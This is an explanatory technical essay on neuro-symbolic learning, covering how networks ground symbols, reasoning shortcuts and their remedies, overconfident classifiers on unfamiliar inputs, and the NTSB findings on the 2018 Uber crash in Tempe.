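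The method needs much more computation as the number of symbols grows. Two digits have 100 possible assignments, while 20 true-or-false symbols have more than a million. DeepProbLog therefore compiles each question into a circuit of additions and multiplications that calculates shared parts only once, and it reuses the circuit for questions with the same structure. Grounding and compiling took 0.01 seconds on average for a digit sum and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game, the largest program in the study. Compilation often greatly reduces the work, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially. Later papers, including *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025), have looked for faster methods.

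### Other ways to attach the rules

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposes the *semantic loss*, a penalty that applies rules only during training, whereas DeepProbLog keeps using its rules afterwards. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs, treated as independent, satisfy a given rule. For example, the rule might be that an object is either a cup or a bowl, but not both. If the network gives each a probability of 0.5, the chance that exactly one is true is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the penalty is smaller. The penalty therefore trains the network to favour one category clearly, even on unlabelled images.

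People supply the output categories, the rule and a few labelled examples. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a plain network with 100 labelled images reached 78.5% accuracy, and adding the semantic loss raised this to 98.4%. Only part of this gain comes from the logic, because an older penalty that simply rewards confident answers reached 96.3%. On pictures of clothing, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7% with 100 labels, but it gave no gain when every image had a label. The trained network does not check its answers against the rule, so they can still break it.

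*Logic tensor networks* replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In a common version, "and" multiplies two degrees, and "for all" takes an average, which engineers can adjust so that the worst cases count for more. Training changes the network's weights to make the whole set of rules as true as possible. For one example in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), people supplied four labels for crabs (blue, orange, male and female), some measurements of labelled crabs, and rules that no crab has both colours or both sexes. These rules took the place of negative examples, such as a list of crabs that were not blue.

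Logic tensor networks came close to DeepProbLog's accuracy on the digit sums. But about one training run in five got stuck near its starting point, and the published figures average the best 10 runs out of 15, so they somewhat overstate typical accuracy. Degrees of truth also behave differently from ordinary logic. If "this is a cup" has degree 0.5, multiplication gives "this is a cup and this is a cup" a degree of 0.25, although the two statements mean the same thing. DeepProbLog would give both a probability of 0.5.

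*Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) describes abductive learning, which works backwards from the answer. "Abduction" here means guessing the facts that would explain an observation. Suppose the network reads two digits as 4 and 5, but the example states that their sum is 14. A reasoning program looks for the smallest correction that gives the right sum. Changing only the 5 would require a 10, which isn't a digit, but changing the 4 to a 9 works. The system then uses 9 and 5 as labels to retrain the network. The reasoning program can be any program that checks consistency, because training never needs to compute a gradient through it.

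Dai and colleagues tried this on images of equations in binary arithmetic. People supplied the symbols 0, 1, + and =, the rule that an equation has the form X + Y = Z, and a general scheme for calculating digit by digit, but the system had to work out the meaning of "+" from equations marked correct or incorrect. *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (2019) reported that the system learned to recognize the digits and the unknown operation together and could then handle longer equations. It learned part of the theory as well as the grounding, though it had no way to add a fifth symbol. Often several corrections fit equally well. *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees* (2023) compared four ways of choosing among them, including choosing at random, and all four exceeded 98% accuracy on small tasks with handwritten true-or-false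 symbols.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) dropped the handwritten rules in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their extractor predicts a list of named properties, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and a second model learns to predict the species from those properties alone. People choose the properties and label them in the training images. The study reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks on birds and knee X-rays. A user could also correct a wrong property, and the second model would update its prediction.

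Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) built *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* for CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions about them. Given a question about the material of a green cylinder that is the same size as a yellow metal cube, the system translates it into a short program that finds the cube, collects the objects of the same size, keeps the green cylinder and looks up its material. People supplied the operations for these programs, and the words in the questions determined which concepts the system learned. It learned what "green" looks like from questions and answers, without labels for the colour or shape of individual objects. It answered about 99% of the questions correctly, in scenes with only a few shapes, colours, sizes and materials.

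### Pretrained models as extractors

These results all predate 2025. They show what training through rules can do, but tests on handwritten digits and CLEVR scenes no longer reveal much about the limits of AI. Researchers are still developing the architectures. *sLTN* (2026) and *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) extend logic tensor networks, and works cited in *sLTN* apply these networks to medical images, music recommendation and manufacturing defect detection.

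The larger change is that builders often no longer train an extractor. They use a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on broad data, and ask it in ordinary language for the values of the symbols. An ordinary program then does the reasoning. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) call this "neuro-symbolic prompting" and compare it with trained extractors on five tasks. Prompting was ahead by 39 percentage points on questions about family relationships in a text and by 15 on CLEVR. Trained extractors were ahead by 11 points on sums of five handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten arithmetic and 31 on naming a plant from a photograph of its leaf.

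The three tasks in which training did better are weaker evidence for it than they look. In the leaf task, the rules identify the plant from the edge, shape and texture of the leaf. Human raters judged the symbols correct for just 16% of the leaves that only the trained system named correctly, so in most of these cases it reached the right answer from a wrong description. Trained extractors also lost more accuracy than foundation models when slight noise was added to the images, by 21 points against 6 in one task. The gap between the two approaches generally narrowed as the foundation models grew, and newer models have since overtaken those in the study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For everyday categories, training an extractor from scratch now seems hard to justify unless the system has to run on small hardware or work with very unusual sensors.

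Pretrained models can also replace human annotators in labelling training data for a concept bottleneck. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) checked such labels against reference annotations, measuring precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds). The best model scored above 90% on both for 112 properties of birds, about 67% for 39 properties of celebrity faces, and just over 30% for 42 properties of simple coloured shapes, though people find the shapes far easier than the birds. Possibly the models' training data included descriptions of feathers and beaks but little that matched the wording of the shape properties. The study left out the largest models because of their cost, so its figures don't show how well the best models would do.

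In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, which covers work up to mid-2026, Mättas, Järv and Tammet require a neuro-symbolic system to have explicit symbols with defined meanings and operations that constrain, check or otherwise take part in what the network does. A language model with a calculator therefore does not automatically qualify. A model that writes a formal plan for a planner to verify meets the condition, but one that only looks up documents does not.

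Prompting makes a vocabulary much easier to change. A programmer can add `stack` to the kitchen robot's list by writing a sentence that describes it and a rule that uses it, with no new training pictures. An open-vocabulary model, which matches images to any phrase, is just as easy to extend. But people usually still write the list and the program. Stein and colleagues describe getting a system to infer both by itself as the significant remaining frontier.

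### Gains

When the reasoner produces the final answer, it derives that answer from the symbols and the rules. In DeepProbLog, an answer that contradicts the rules under every possible assignment has a probability of zero, whatever the input. This matters where a law or safety requirement restricts the output. The guarantee applies only to the symbols, though, so a car that always stops when `red_light` is true will still drive through a red light that the extractor has missed.

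Engineers can also reuse the parts. Manhaeve and colleagues took a digit network they had trained on sums of single digits and put it, without further training, into a program that adds two-digit numbers. The program got 93.4% of the sums right, against 95.2% for a network trained on the larger task, a difference they did not consider significant. An ordinary network trained directly on the larger task reached only 61%, even with 15,000 examples. To get the same kind of transfer in the driving task, a programmer would edit a traffic rule and leave the extractor unchanged.

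Users can also inspect the steps. If the program outputs 68 for 38 + 25, a user can look at the digits the extractor produced and see which ones it misread.

### Errors that multiply and details that disappear

A reasoner that relies on many symbols needs all of them to be right. If an extractor gets each of 20 symbols right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, all 20 are right only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. With 100 symbols, this falls to 37%. The digit experiments fit this pattern. DeepProbLog got 97.2% of sums right with two images. If errors were independent, it would get about 0.972² ≈ 94.5% right with four images, which is close to the 93.4% and 95.2% that Manhaeve and colleagues measured.

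Real errors are often correlated. Fog may spoil ten symbols in one picture and none in the next hundred, so more pictures are entirely correct than calculated. Many answers also depend on only a few of the symbols, so errors in the others do not affect them. A long chain of rules that uses all 20 is exposed to every error, and an early mistake can affect every later step.

The reasoner also loses any information that the vocabulary leaves out. In the driving task, `pedestrian` is true of both a child one metre from the car and a man on a distant crossing. The extractor's inner layers may well encode the difference, but the rule can't use it, so the car stops for both.

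Some of the missing information can still get through if a later model learns from the extractor's scores. If the extractor tends to give nearby pedestrians 0.98 and distant ones 0.7, a trained final layer could learn that 0.7 usually means "far away" and let the car continue. Researchers call this *leakage*. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) found that learned concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Leakage can raise accuracy, but it makes the symbols misleading to inspect. A user who reads 0.7 as "probably a pedestrian" and corrects it to 1 because she can see one would unknowingly make the final layer treat the pedestrian as close.

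Handwritten rules allow less leakage than a learned final layer because they use a score only as a probability. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 also blocks most of the leakage, but it loses the distance again. A programmer could keep both the distance and a clear meaning by adding the symbol `pedestrian_near`, but only if someone had noticed that distance mattered.

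## Correct answers from wrongly grounded symbols

A programmer who adds `pedestrian_near` to the list can't be sure the network will use it for nearby pedestrians. A network trained only on final answers may use the symbol for something else and still answer correctly, which is called a reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues define these shortcuts by comparing the true symbol values in an input with the values the network produces.

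Call the true values g, for instance "a red light and no pedestrian". Call the network's values for the same input α(g), and let β(g) be the answer that the background rules give for g. The mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one g and yet

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

If α turns "a red light and no pedestrian" into "a pedestrian and no red light", for example, the rules give "stop" for both.

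An ordinary misclassification raises the loss during training. If a network that learns from sums reads a smudged 4 as a 9, the sum comes out 5 too high, and the next training step pushes the network towards the right digit. A shortcut always produces the right answer, so training doesn't correct it.

A spurious correlation is an accidental link between some feature of the input and the answer. A network might learn to stop whenever the road is wet, because it was raining when the camera recorded most of the red lights. Pictures taken in dry weather would expose the mistake. But a network that swaps `pedestrian` and `red_light` may detect both perfectly in any weather and report each under the other's name. Its answers about whether to stop stay correct even on a training set with every combination of lights and pedestrians.

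### Counting the groundings that fit

Suppose a training set contains only two kinds of example: a handwritten 2 and 3 with the sum 5, and a handwritten 4 and 5 with the sum 9. The network classifies each image separately and can assign each kind of digit any value from 0 to 9.

A network can read the 2s and 3s in six ways that add up to 5, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0, and the 4s and 5s in ten ways that add up to 9. Any of the six can go with any of the ten, so 6 × 10 = 60 mappings fit the data. One is the intended mapping and the other 59 are shortcuts. For example, a network that read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 would get every training sum right, but given a 2 and a 4, it would answer 7 instead of 6.

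A million more examples of the same two sums would still leave 60 mappings, but new combinations can rule most of them out. If the data also include 2 + 4 = 6, the reading of the 2s determines all the others, and only six mappings remain. If they include 2 + 2 = 4 as well, the 2s must be read as 2s, and only the intended mapping is left.

The driving rule is harder to repair in this way. A red light and a pedestrian can each be present or absent, and three of the four combinations require the car to stop. A very flexible network could report each of these three as itself or as either of the other two, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings with perfect answers, 26 of them shortcuts. All 26 remain even if the training data already include all four combinations, so more pictures won't remove them.

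Swapping `pedestrian` and `red_light` causes no wrong answers until somebody changes the rules. For example, engineers might reuse the extractor in an ambulance and add a rule that lets the ambulance proceed in an emergency, even through a red light, as long as no pedestrian is present.

| In front of the ambulance | Symbols the network reports | Original rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
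| Red light only | `pedestrian` | Stop (correct) | Stop (it may go) |
| Pedestrian only | `red_light` | Stop (correct) | Go (it must stop) |
| Both | Both | Stop (correct) | Stop (correct) |
| Neither | Neither | Go (correct) | Go (correct) |

The ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives at a person in the road. The new rule is sensible, and the extractor is still just as accurate on the old task.

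### What determines the number of shortcuts

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings α that satisfy the equation above, minus one for the intended mapping. Marconato and colleagues attribute this number to four causes, each corresponding to a part of the count.

The rules matter because they determine how many combinations of symbols share an answer. Take two symbols, c₁ and c₂, that can each be 0 or 1. If the rule is 2c₁ + c₂, the four combinations give four different answers, so a network that gets every answer right must have the right symbols. If the rule is "c₁ or c₂", three combinations give the same answer, so the network can mistake one of them for another and still answer correctly.

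In the digit example, widening the data coverage by two sums reduced the 60 possible mappings to one. Wider coverage cannot remove the ambiguity when the rules treat two symbols alike, as the driving rule does.

The flexibility of the network determines which mappings it can learn. For example, a system might be given images of two handwritten bits and have to output whether they differ. A network that reads both images together can learn 16 mappings that always give the right answer. Only one of them identifies the bits correctly, so the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit separately, with the same weights for both, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

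Finally, the loss function determines which mappings count as successful. The usual loss measures only whether the final answer is correct. Engineers can add terms that penalize some shortcuts, such as giving two different digits the same symbol.

Switching to another neuro-symbolic architecture doesn't help by itself. DeepProbLog, logic tensor networks and abductive learning all follow the same rules when the extractor is certain of its symbols, so they share all the *deterministic* shortcuts, in which the extractor always maps each true combination to one particular combination, right or wrong. A network can also learn a mixture, such as labelling a pedestrian `pedestrian` half the time and `red_light` the other half.

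The main positive result is an identifiability theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues (2025), which Marconato and colleagues restate. It makes four assumptions:

- The true symbol values contain everything about the input that matters for the answer, and the background rules are the ones that produced the training answers.
- Each input has one definite set of true symbol values.
- The rules give exactly one answer for each set of symbol values.
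- The reasoner cannot become more certain of an answer by dividing its belief between two sets of symbols that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog meets this condition.

If these hold and there are no deterministic shortcuts, any network that fits the answers as well as possible, given unlimited data, has the intended grounding on the kind of data it learned from. Engineers can therefore ignore mixtures and concentrate on removing the deterministic shortcuts.

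These assumptions are hard to meet in real driving. A half-hidden pedestrian may not have a definite true value, and a list without distances leaves out information that matters for braking. The condition of zero shortcuts is even harder to meet. If the network can learn any mapping, the condition fails whenever two combinations in the data share an answer, even with unlimited data.

Restricting the network makes the condition easier to meet. Wang and colleagues (2023) studied systems that read each object separately with the same network. They showed that errors in the symbols must disappear as errors in the answers do, provided that repeating a symbol gives a different answer for each symbol. This is true of addition, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums, but not of checking whether two bits differ, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. The result explains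 why Manhaeve and colleagues could use their digit network on two-digit numbers without retraining it. The network had learned from a full range of sums, which left no shortcuts. The guarantee is weaker for a network that still makes mistakes, because with two digits the bound on symbol errors shrinks only with the square root of the errors in the sums.

### Checking a task before training

Because the count depends only on the rules, the data coverage and the allowed mappings, engineers can in principle calculate it before training. This is difficult because there are so many candidate mappings. Three true-or-false symbols have eight combinations, and there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, ways to map eight combinations to eight.

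*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program for this purpose, countrss. It writes the conditions on a valid mapping as one large logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. To keep the formula manageable, the program assumes that the network handles the symbols separately, so it can miss shortcuts that a more flexible network could learn.

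In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) ask the simpler question of whether any mapping other than the intended one fits. Their program searches for all valid mappings and, if it finds extra ones, adds constraints until only the intended one is left. They tested it on eight benchmark domains and proved that the question is coNP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly in every case.

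Takemura and colleagues show that symbols can be wrongly grounded without breaking any rules, even when no two of them can trade places. Suppose a system has to name the season in a photograph, and its only rules are that spring follows winter, summer follows spring, autumn follows summer and winter follows autumn. Swapping any two seasons breaks at least one rule. But if the network shifts every name forward by one, labelling winter pictures `spring`, spring pictures `summer` and so on, all four rules still hold.

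### Shortcuts in experiments

A well-known dispute about grounding concerns SATNet, a network layer that learns logical rules from examples instead of being given them. In a test called visual Sudoku, SATNet and an image network together had to complete puzzles shown in pictures with handwritten digits. They did well enough that they seemed to have learned both the digits and the rules of Sudoku.

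However, a completed grid repeats the given digits in their original cells, so the training answers contained a label for every digit image in the puzzle. *On Symbol Grounding in Machine Learning* (Topan, 2022) recounts how critics exposed this "label leakage". When Chang and colleagues (2020) removed the leaked labels, the system's accuracy on test puzzles fell to 0%.

Strictly speaking, SATNet had not taken a reasoning shortcut, because its answers became wrong too. But its earlier score had not shown that the grounding came from people's labels. The rules of Sudoku could not have grounded the digits alone, because they treat all nine alike. The digits of a correct grid can be renamed in 9! = 362,880 ways, and every resulting grid obeys the rules.

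Topan and colleagues published a fix in 2021. Their system first groups the digit images by appearance, without labels, and then works out which group goes with which symbol while it learns the puzzle. It set a new record on the harder version of the test, which has no leaked labels. The fix depends on finding the right groups. Topan and colleagues imagine a Sudoku that uses pictures of animals, which a system could group by species, colour or the direction the animal is facing. Handwritten digits are easier because they differ mainly in shape, which is what the puzzle depends on.

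The benchmark suite rsbench, which Bortolotti and colleagues released together with countrss, deals with shortcuts in the strict sense. Its tasks include sums, logical formulas, patterns of coloured shapes and traffic scenes. In one digit task, the training data contain only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and the vocabulary runs from 0 to 4. The first two sums determine how the network must read the 0s and 1s. It can still read the 2s, 3s and 4s in three ways: correctly, as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. A network with either wrong reading makes no mistakes in training but answers 3 + 4 with 5 or 3 instead of 7. To expose such networks, researchers can use rsbench to generate test sets with combinations that never occur in training.

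Its hardest tasks show dashcam pictures and ask which of four actions are possible, which depends on 20 related symbols such as lights, signs and pedestrians. Bortolotti and colleagues tested neuro-symbolic systems and ordinary networks, and concluded that learning good concepts was "a far-from-solved problem" for both.

That was in 2024, but the July 2026 review by Marconato and colleagues still lists no remedy that prevents all shortcuts on the real dashboard pictures. Four kinds of remedy, including labels for the symbols, have failed on those pictures, and nobody has tested the others there. In the leaf experiment by Stein and colleagues, which used another kind of photograph, the trained extractor also often reached the right plant from a wrong description.

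Nobody knows how often shortcuts occur outside research. Researchers designed several of these tasks to contain shortcuts so that they could study them. Even where 59 shortcuts are possible, a network may not learn any of them, because its inductive bias might favour the intended mapping. But the training procedure does not reward that mapping over the others, and ordinary test scores would not show which one the network had learned.

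### Remedies

For the four-digit example, each row shows how many of the 60 mappings remain when one remedy is used together with the sums 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9.

| Addition | Mappings left |
|---|---|
| A penalty for giving two kinds of digit the same symbol | 36 |
| Which digit in each pair is larger | 15 |
| Labels for the 2s | 10 |
| The product of each pair | 4 |
| Labels for the 2s and the 4s | 1 |
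| The product and the larger digit | 1 |

*Labels for symbols* are the most direct remedy. Two labelled digits are enough here because the sums then determine the other two. But a flexible network that reads a whole scene at once might fit the labelled combinations and misread the rest. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, and each extra true-or-false symbol doubles the number of combinations. Reading each object separately avoids most of this labelling, if the system can find the objects. Foundation models can supply labels with little human effort, but their mistakes on some simple properties would enter the training data.

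Engineers can label just a few examples of each symbol instead of all of them. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) average the network's internal representations of those examples to get a "prototype" for each symbol. The network then assigns a symbol to an input according to how close the input is to each prototype. If the concepts form separate clusters, one labelled example per concept removes as many deterministic shortcuts as full labelling. Marconato and colleagues report that this method prevented all shortcuts on digits, coloured shapes and simple 3D scenes, but not on the dashboard pictures.

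*Training on several tasks at once* forces one set of symbols to satisfy more rules. How much this helps depends on the tasks, as the difference between 15 and 4 in the table shows. Adding products to these two sums still leaves shortcuts, because multiplication, like addition, ignores order. A network can read every 2 as a 3 and every 3 as a 2 and still get 5 and 6, and it can swap the 4s and 5s in the same way. Marconato and colleagues say, incorrectly, that only the intended mapping remains. Information about which digit is larger removes these swaps. Each extra task needs its own answers in the training data, and researchers have no efficient general method for designing a set of tasks that removes every shortcut.

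*Changing the rules* can have the same effect without more labels. For the car, an engineer could add the rule that `red_light` and `green_light` are never both true. If a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, the network can no longer report the pedestrian as a red light without breaking this rule. This works only if the training data includes such pictures and the network already recognizes green lights. A network that doesn't recognize them could satisfy the new rule by never reporting a green light. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats such empty compliance as a separate problem from giving symbols the wrong interpretation. Some rules also can't be changed without changing the task, as when a constraint is added to addition.

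*Reconstruction* adds a second network, a decoder, which redraws the input from the symbols. If the extractor gives 2s and 4s the same symbol, the decoder can't redraw both accurately, and the loss rises. This corresponds to the penalty in the first row of the table, which removes 24 mappings that merge digits but none that only shuffle them, such as the one that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. The decoder also makes training slower and more complicated. For street scenes, it would have to redraw each pedestrian separately from the background, so engineers would first need to outline each one.

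*Entropy terms* are much easier to use. They reward the network for spreading its predictions over all the symbols across a batch of inputs, which discourages it from using only a few. But a network that swaps `pedestrian` and `red_light` may still use both as often as it should, and no one has proved that an entropy term reduces the number of shortcuts.

Merged symbols are worse than swapped ones because engineers can sometimes repair a swap after training. If a network consistently calls 4s `8` and 8s `4`, they can detect this with a few labelled examples and exchange the names. If it calls both digits `6`, renaming the symbol can't separate 4s from 8s.

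### Models that report their own uncertainty

When no practical remedy removes every shortcut, a system can at least indicate which of its symbols are doubtful. Most neuro-symbolic systems do not do this by default and tend to assign high confidence even to badly grounded symbols.

The bears method, published by Marconato and colleagues in 2024, trains five to ten extractors on the same answers and rewards differences in how they ground the symbols. One might use `red_light` for pedestrians while another uses `pedestrian` for them, so their averaged predictions are uncertain for both symbols. Their predictions for `green_light` match if the rules and data leave only one way to ground it. A user would then know to trust `green_light` and to doubt the other two. Comparing extractors also tests for shortcuts, since extractors that all give the right answers but ground a symbol differently cannot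 all have grounded it correctly. Agreement is weaker evidence, because they may all have the same wrong grounding.

A single ordinary extractor has trouble expressing this kind of doubt. Suppose there is a pedestrian and no red light ahead of the car, and the extractor gives each symbol a probability of 0.5. If the reasoner treats the symbols as independent, it calculates a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that neither is true and the car may go. But every extractor in the group reports one or the other, so each would make the car stop. In 2025 van Krieken and colleagues proved that the independence assumption prevents systems with most kinds of reasoner from properly representing their uncertainty about shortcuts. Their later system, NeSyDM (2026), fills in the symbols step by step, so that each can depend on those already filled in. It needs only one extractor. In experiments, its confidence fitted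 its accuracy at least as well as that of bears, and it was at least as good at recognizing concepts in unfamiliar conditions.

These methods do not correct the wrong grounding, but they can reduce the work of labelling, because people can label only the symbols the system is uncertain about.

### When a shortcut does no harm

Marconato and colleagues note that neuro-symbolic systems with shortcuts can still be useful. By definition, a shortcut gives the right answers on the combinations in the training data, and the answers are still guaranteed to follow from the rules and the predicted symbols. Shortcuts therefore do no harm to someone who wants only accurate, valid answers and will use the system under the same rules and in familiar conditions.

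Some useful systems can work with wrongly grounded symbols. A program that adds up two columns of scanned figures can use any private code for the digits, as long as the totals are right for every combination it will be given. Shortcuts can also be harmless for an agent with a single task. In one experiment on reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the agent had to collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door. The task treated the two objects alike, so the agent could swap their symbols without affecting its performance.

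This defence has less force for the systems that people most want to build this way. People usually choose a perception-to-symbol pipeline over an ordinary network partly so that they can reuse its parts and read its explanations. If a car correctly stops for a child but logs `red_light` as the reason, anyone who reads the log will misunderstand why it stopped. Wrong groundings can also spread. If engineers later add a `stop_sign` symbol and a rule that the car must stop for one, the network may group stop signs with whatever it already calls `red_light`. "Familiar conditions" must also include familiar combinations, which are hard to guarantee on a public road.

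### What a proof about pedestrians covers

Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee than testing because it proves that a system has a property for every input within a stated range. Engineers write the property in logic, translate the network into the same language, and use a program to search for a violation. They might want to prove, for example, that a self-driving car always stops when a pedestrian is on the road.

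No one can write a formula over millions of pixel values that picks out exactly the pictures containing pedestrians. Engineers therefore use the symbol `pedestrian` to state the property they want to prove, and let a trained extractor, perhaps from another company, determine when the symbol is true. They can prove only that the car stops whenever that extractor outputs `pedestrian`.

The verification program would correctly find no violation for the ambulance with swapped symbols, because the emergency rule never lets it proceed while `pedestrian` is true. But with the symbols swapped, `pedestrian` is true when the light is red. The proof would therefore guarantee that the ambulance never drives through a red light, which doesn't protect the people crossing in front of it.

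Engineers can measure the grounding on pictures that people have labelled. If the extractor outputs `pedestrian` for 95% of the scenes that contain one, the proof covers those scenes but not the other 5%. The 95% figure is measured, not proved, and applies only to scenes like those in the test.

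## Inputs that fit none of the listed categories

An extractor that grounds every symbol correctly will still receive inputs that its list has no symbol for. Suppose a kitchen robot's list is `cup`, `bowl` and `plate`, and its camera is pointing at a whisk. All three labels are wrong, but a *closed-set classifier* will output one of them anyway, because it must assign every input to one of its listed categories.

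### Scores that must add up to one

Most closed-set classifiers end in a softmax, as the digit network in DeepProbLog does. To get a category's probability, the softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of that category's raw score and divides the result by the total for the whole list:

P(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j), over every category j on the list

Suppose the whisk gets a score of 2 for `cup`, 1 for `bowl` and 0 for `plate`. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The three probabilities always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these".

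The softmax result also depends only on the differences between the scores, not on their overall level. Scores of −98, −99 and −100 would give the same three percentages, even if such low scores meant that the object looked nothing like a cup, a bowl or a plate. But if the whisk's original scores were ten times larger, at 20, 10 and 0, the differences would also be ten times larger. The probability of `cup` would then rise from 66.5% to over 99.99%, although the order of the categories would be the same.

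Some extractors instead give each symbol its own yes-or-no probability, as in the driving task with `green_light`, `red_light` and `pedestrian`. All three probabilities can be low at once, so the output can indicate that an input fits none of the categories. But the reasoner still acts on that output. If a fallen tree blocks the road and there is no red light or pedestrian, the rule lets the car go, even though the extractor has given every symbol the right value.

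### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the probabilities from a common type of classifier can become less even as its inputs become stranger, which is the opposite of what would help. This type, the ReLU network, is built from units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

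If all the numbers in an input are multiplied by a growing factor α, the input eventually stays in one region, because there are only finitely many. From then on, each score changes linearly with α. For example, the score for `cup` might be 3α + 1 and the score for `bowl` 2α + 4. If these formulas already hold at α = 1, the scores are 4 and 6, and the network gives `bowl` a probability of 88%. At α = 10 they are 31 and 24, and `cup` gets 99.9%. The gap keeps widening, so the probability of `cup` approaches 100%, although the input resembles the training data less and less. Hein and colleagues show that this happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two categories have exactly the same slopes within a region.

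A common fix for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant. This doesn't help here, because the gap between them still grows without limit. The problem comes from the type of network. In a radial basis function network, the scores depend on how close an input is to stored examples, and the probabilities become almost equal when the input is far from all of them.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because a pixel has a maximum brightness, so α can't grow for ever. Hein and colleagues still produced noise images that their networks classified with high confidence. They reduced the effect by adding noise images to the training data and penalizing the networks for favouring any category on them, including on the worst variation they could find near each image. This also lowered the networks' confidence on pictures from unrelated collections. *Preventing Arbitrarily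 High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that provably dominates the original ones as a ReLU network's input moves far from the data.

Both remedies are meant for inputs far from the training data. A photograph of a whisk on a kitchen counter is much closer, since it has the same lighting, background and kinds of edges as the photographs of cups.

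### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving at about 45 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

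The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or, if it was unknown, "other". It predicted the object's path from the typical goal of objects with that label and from the object's tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the history and treated the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
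|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the test vehicle's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
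| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early and kept detecting her. Her successive positions would have shown that she was walking across the lanes, but the system discarded them each time it changed her label. Even when a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the system predicted her path wrongly because it relied on the label's typical goal, and vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane. The system assigned no goal to objects labeled "other" and treated them as stationary, ignoring them unless they were directly in the car's way.

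The label `pedestrian` was on the list, but the system never applied it to the woman. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her speed that she was crossing. The designers had not planned for jaywalking, although people at the company knew that it happened. The human operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered it.

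The crash is therefore only partly a case of a missing category. The list already had the right label and an "unknown" option. But the designers made too much depend on the label, and they had the software assume that an "unknown" object would stay where it was, which was dangerous. Uber later changed this part of the software without relying on new labels. The revised system keeps an object's tracking history when its label changes, and it can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

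The NTSB gave another probable cause, that the operator was not watching the road because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a video. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. The contributing factors the Board listed included the company's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the state's insufficient oversight of testing.

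The braking design removed another chance to avoid the crash. When the system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid a collision altogether. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A car with a poor list of categories can therefore still be reasonably safe if something else stops it.

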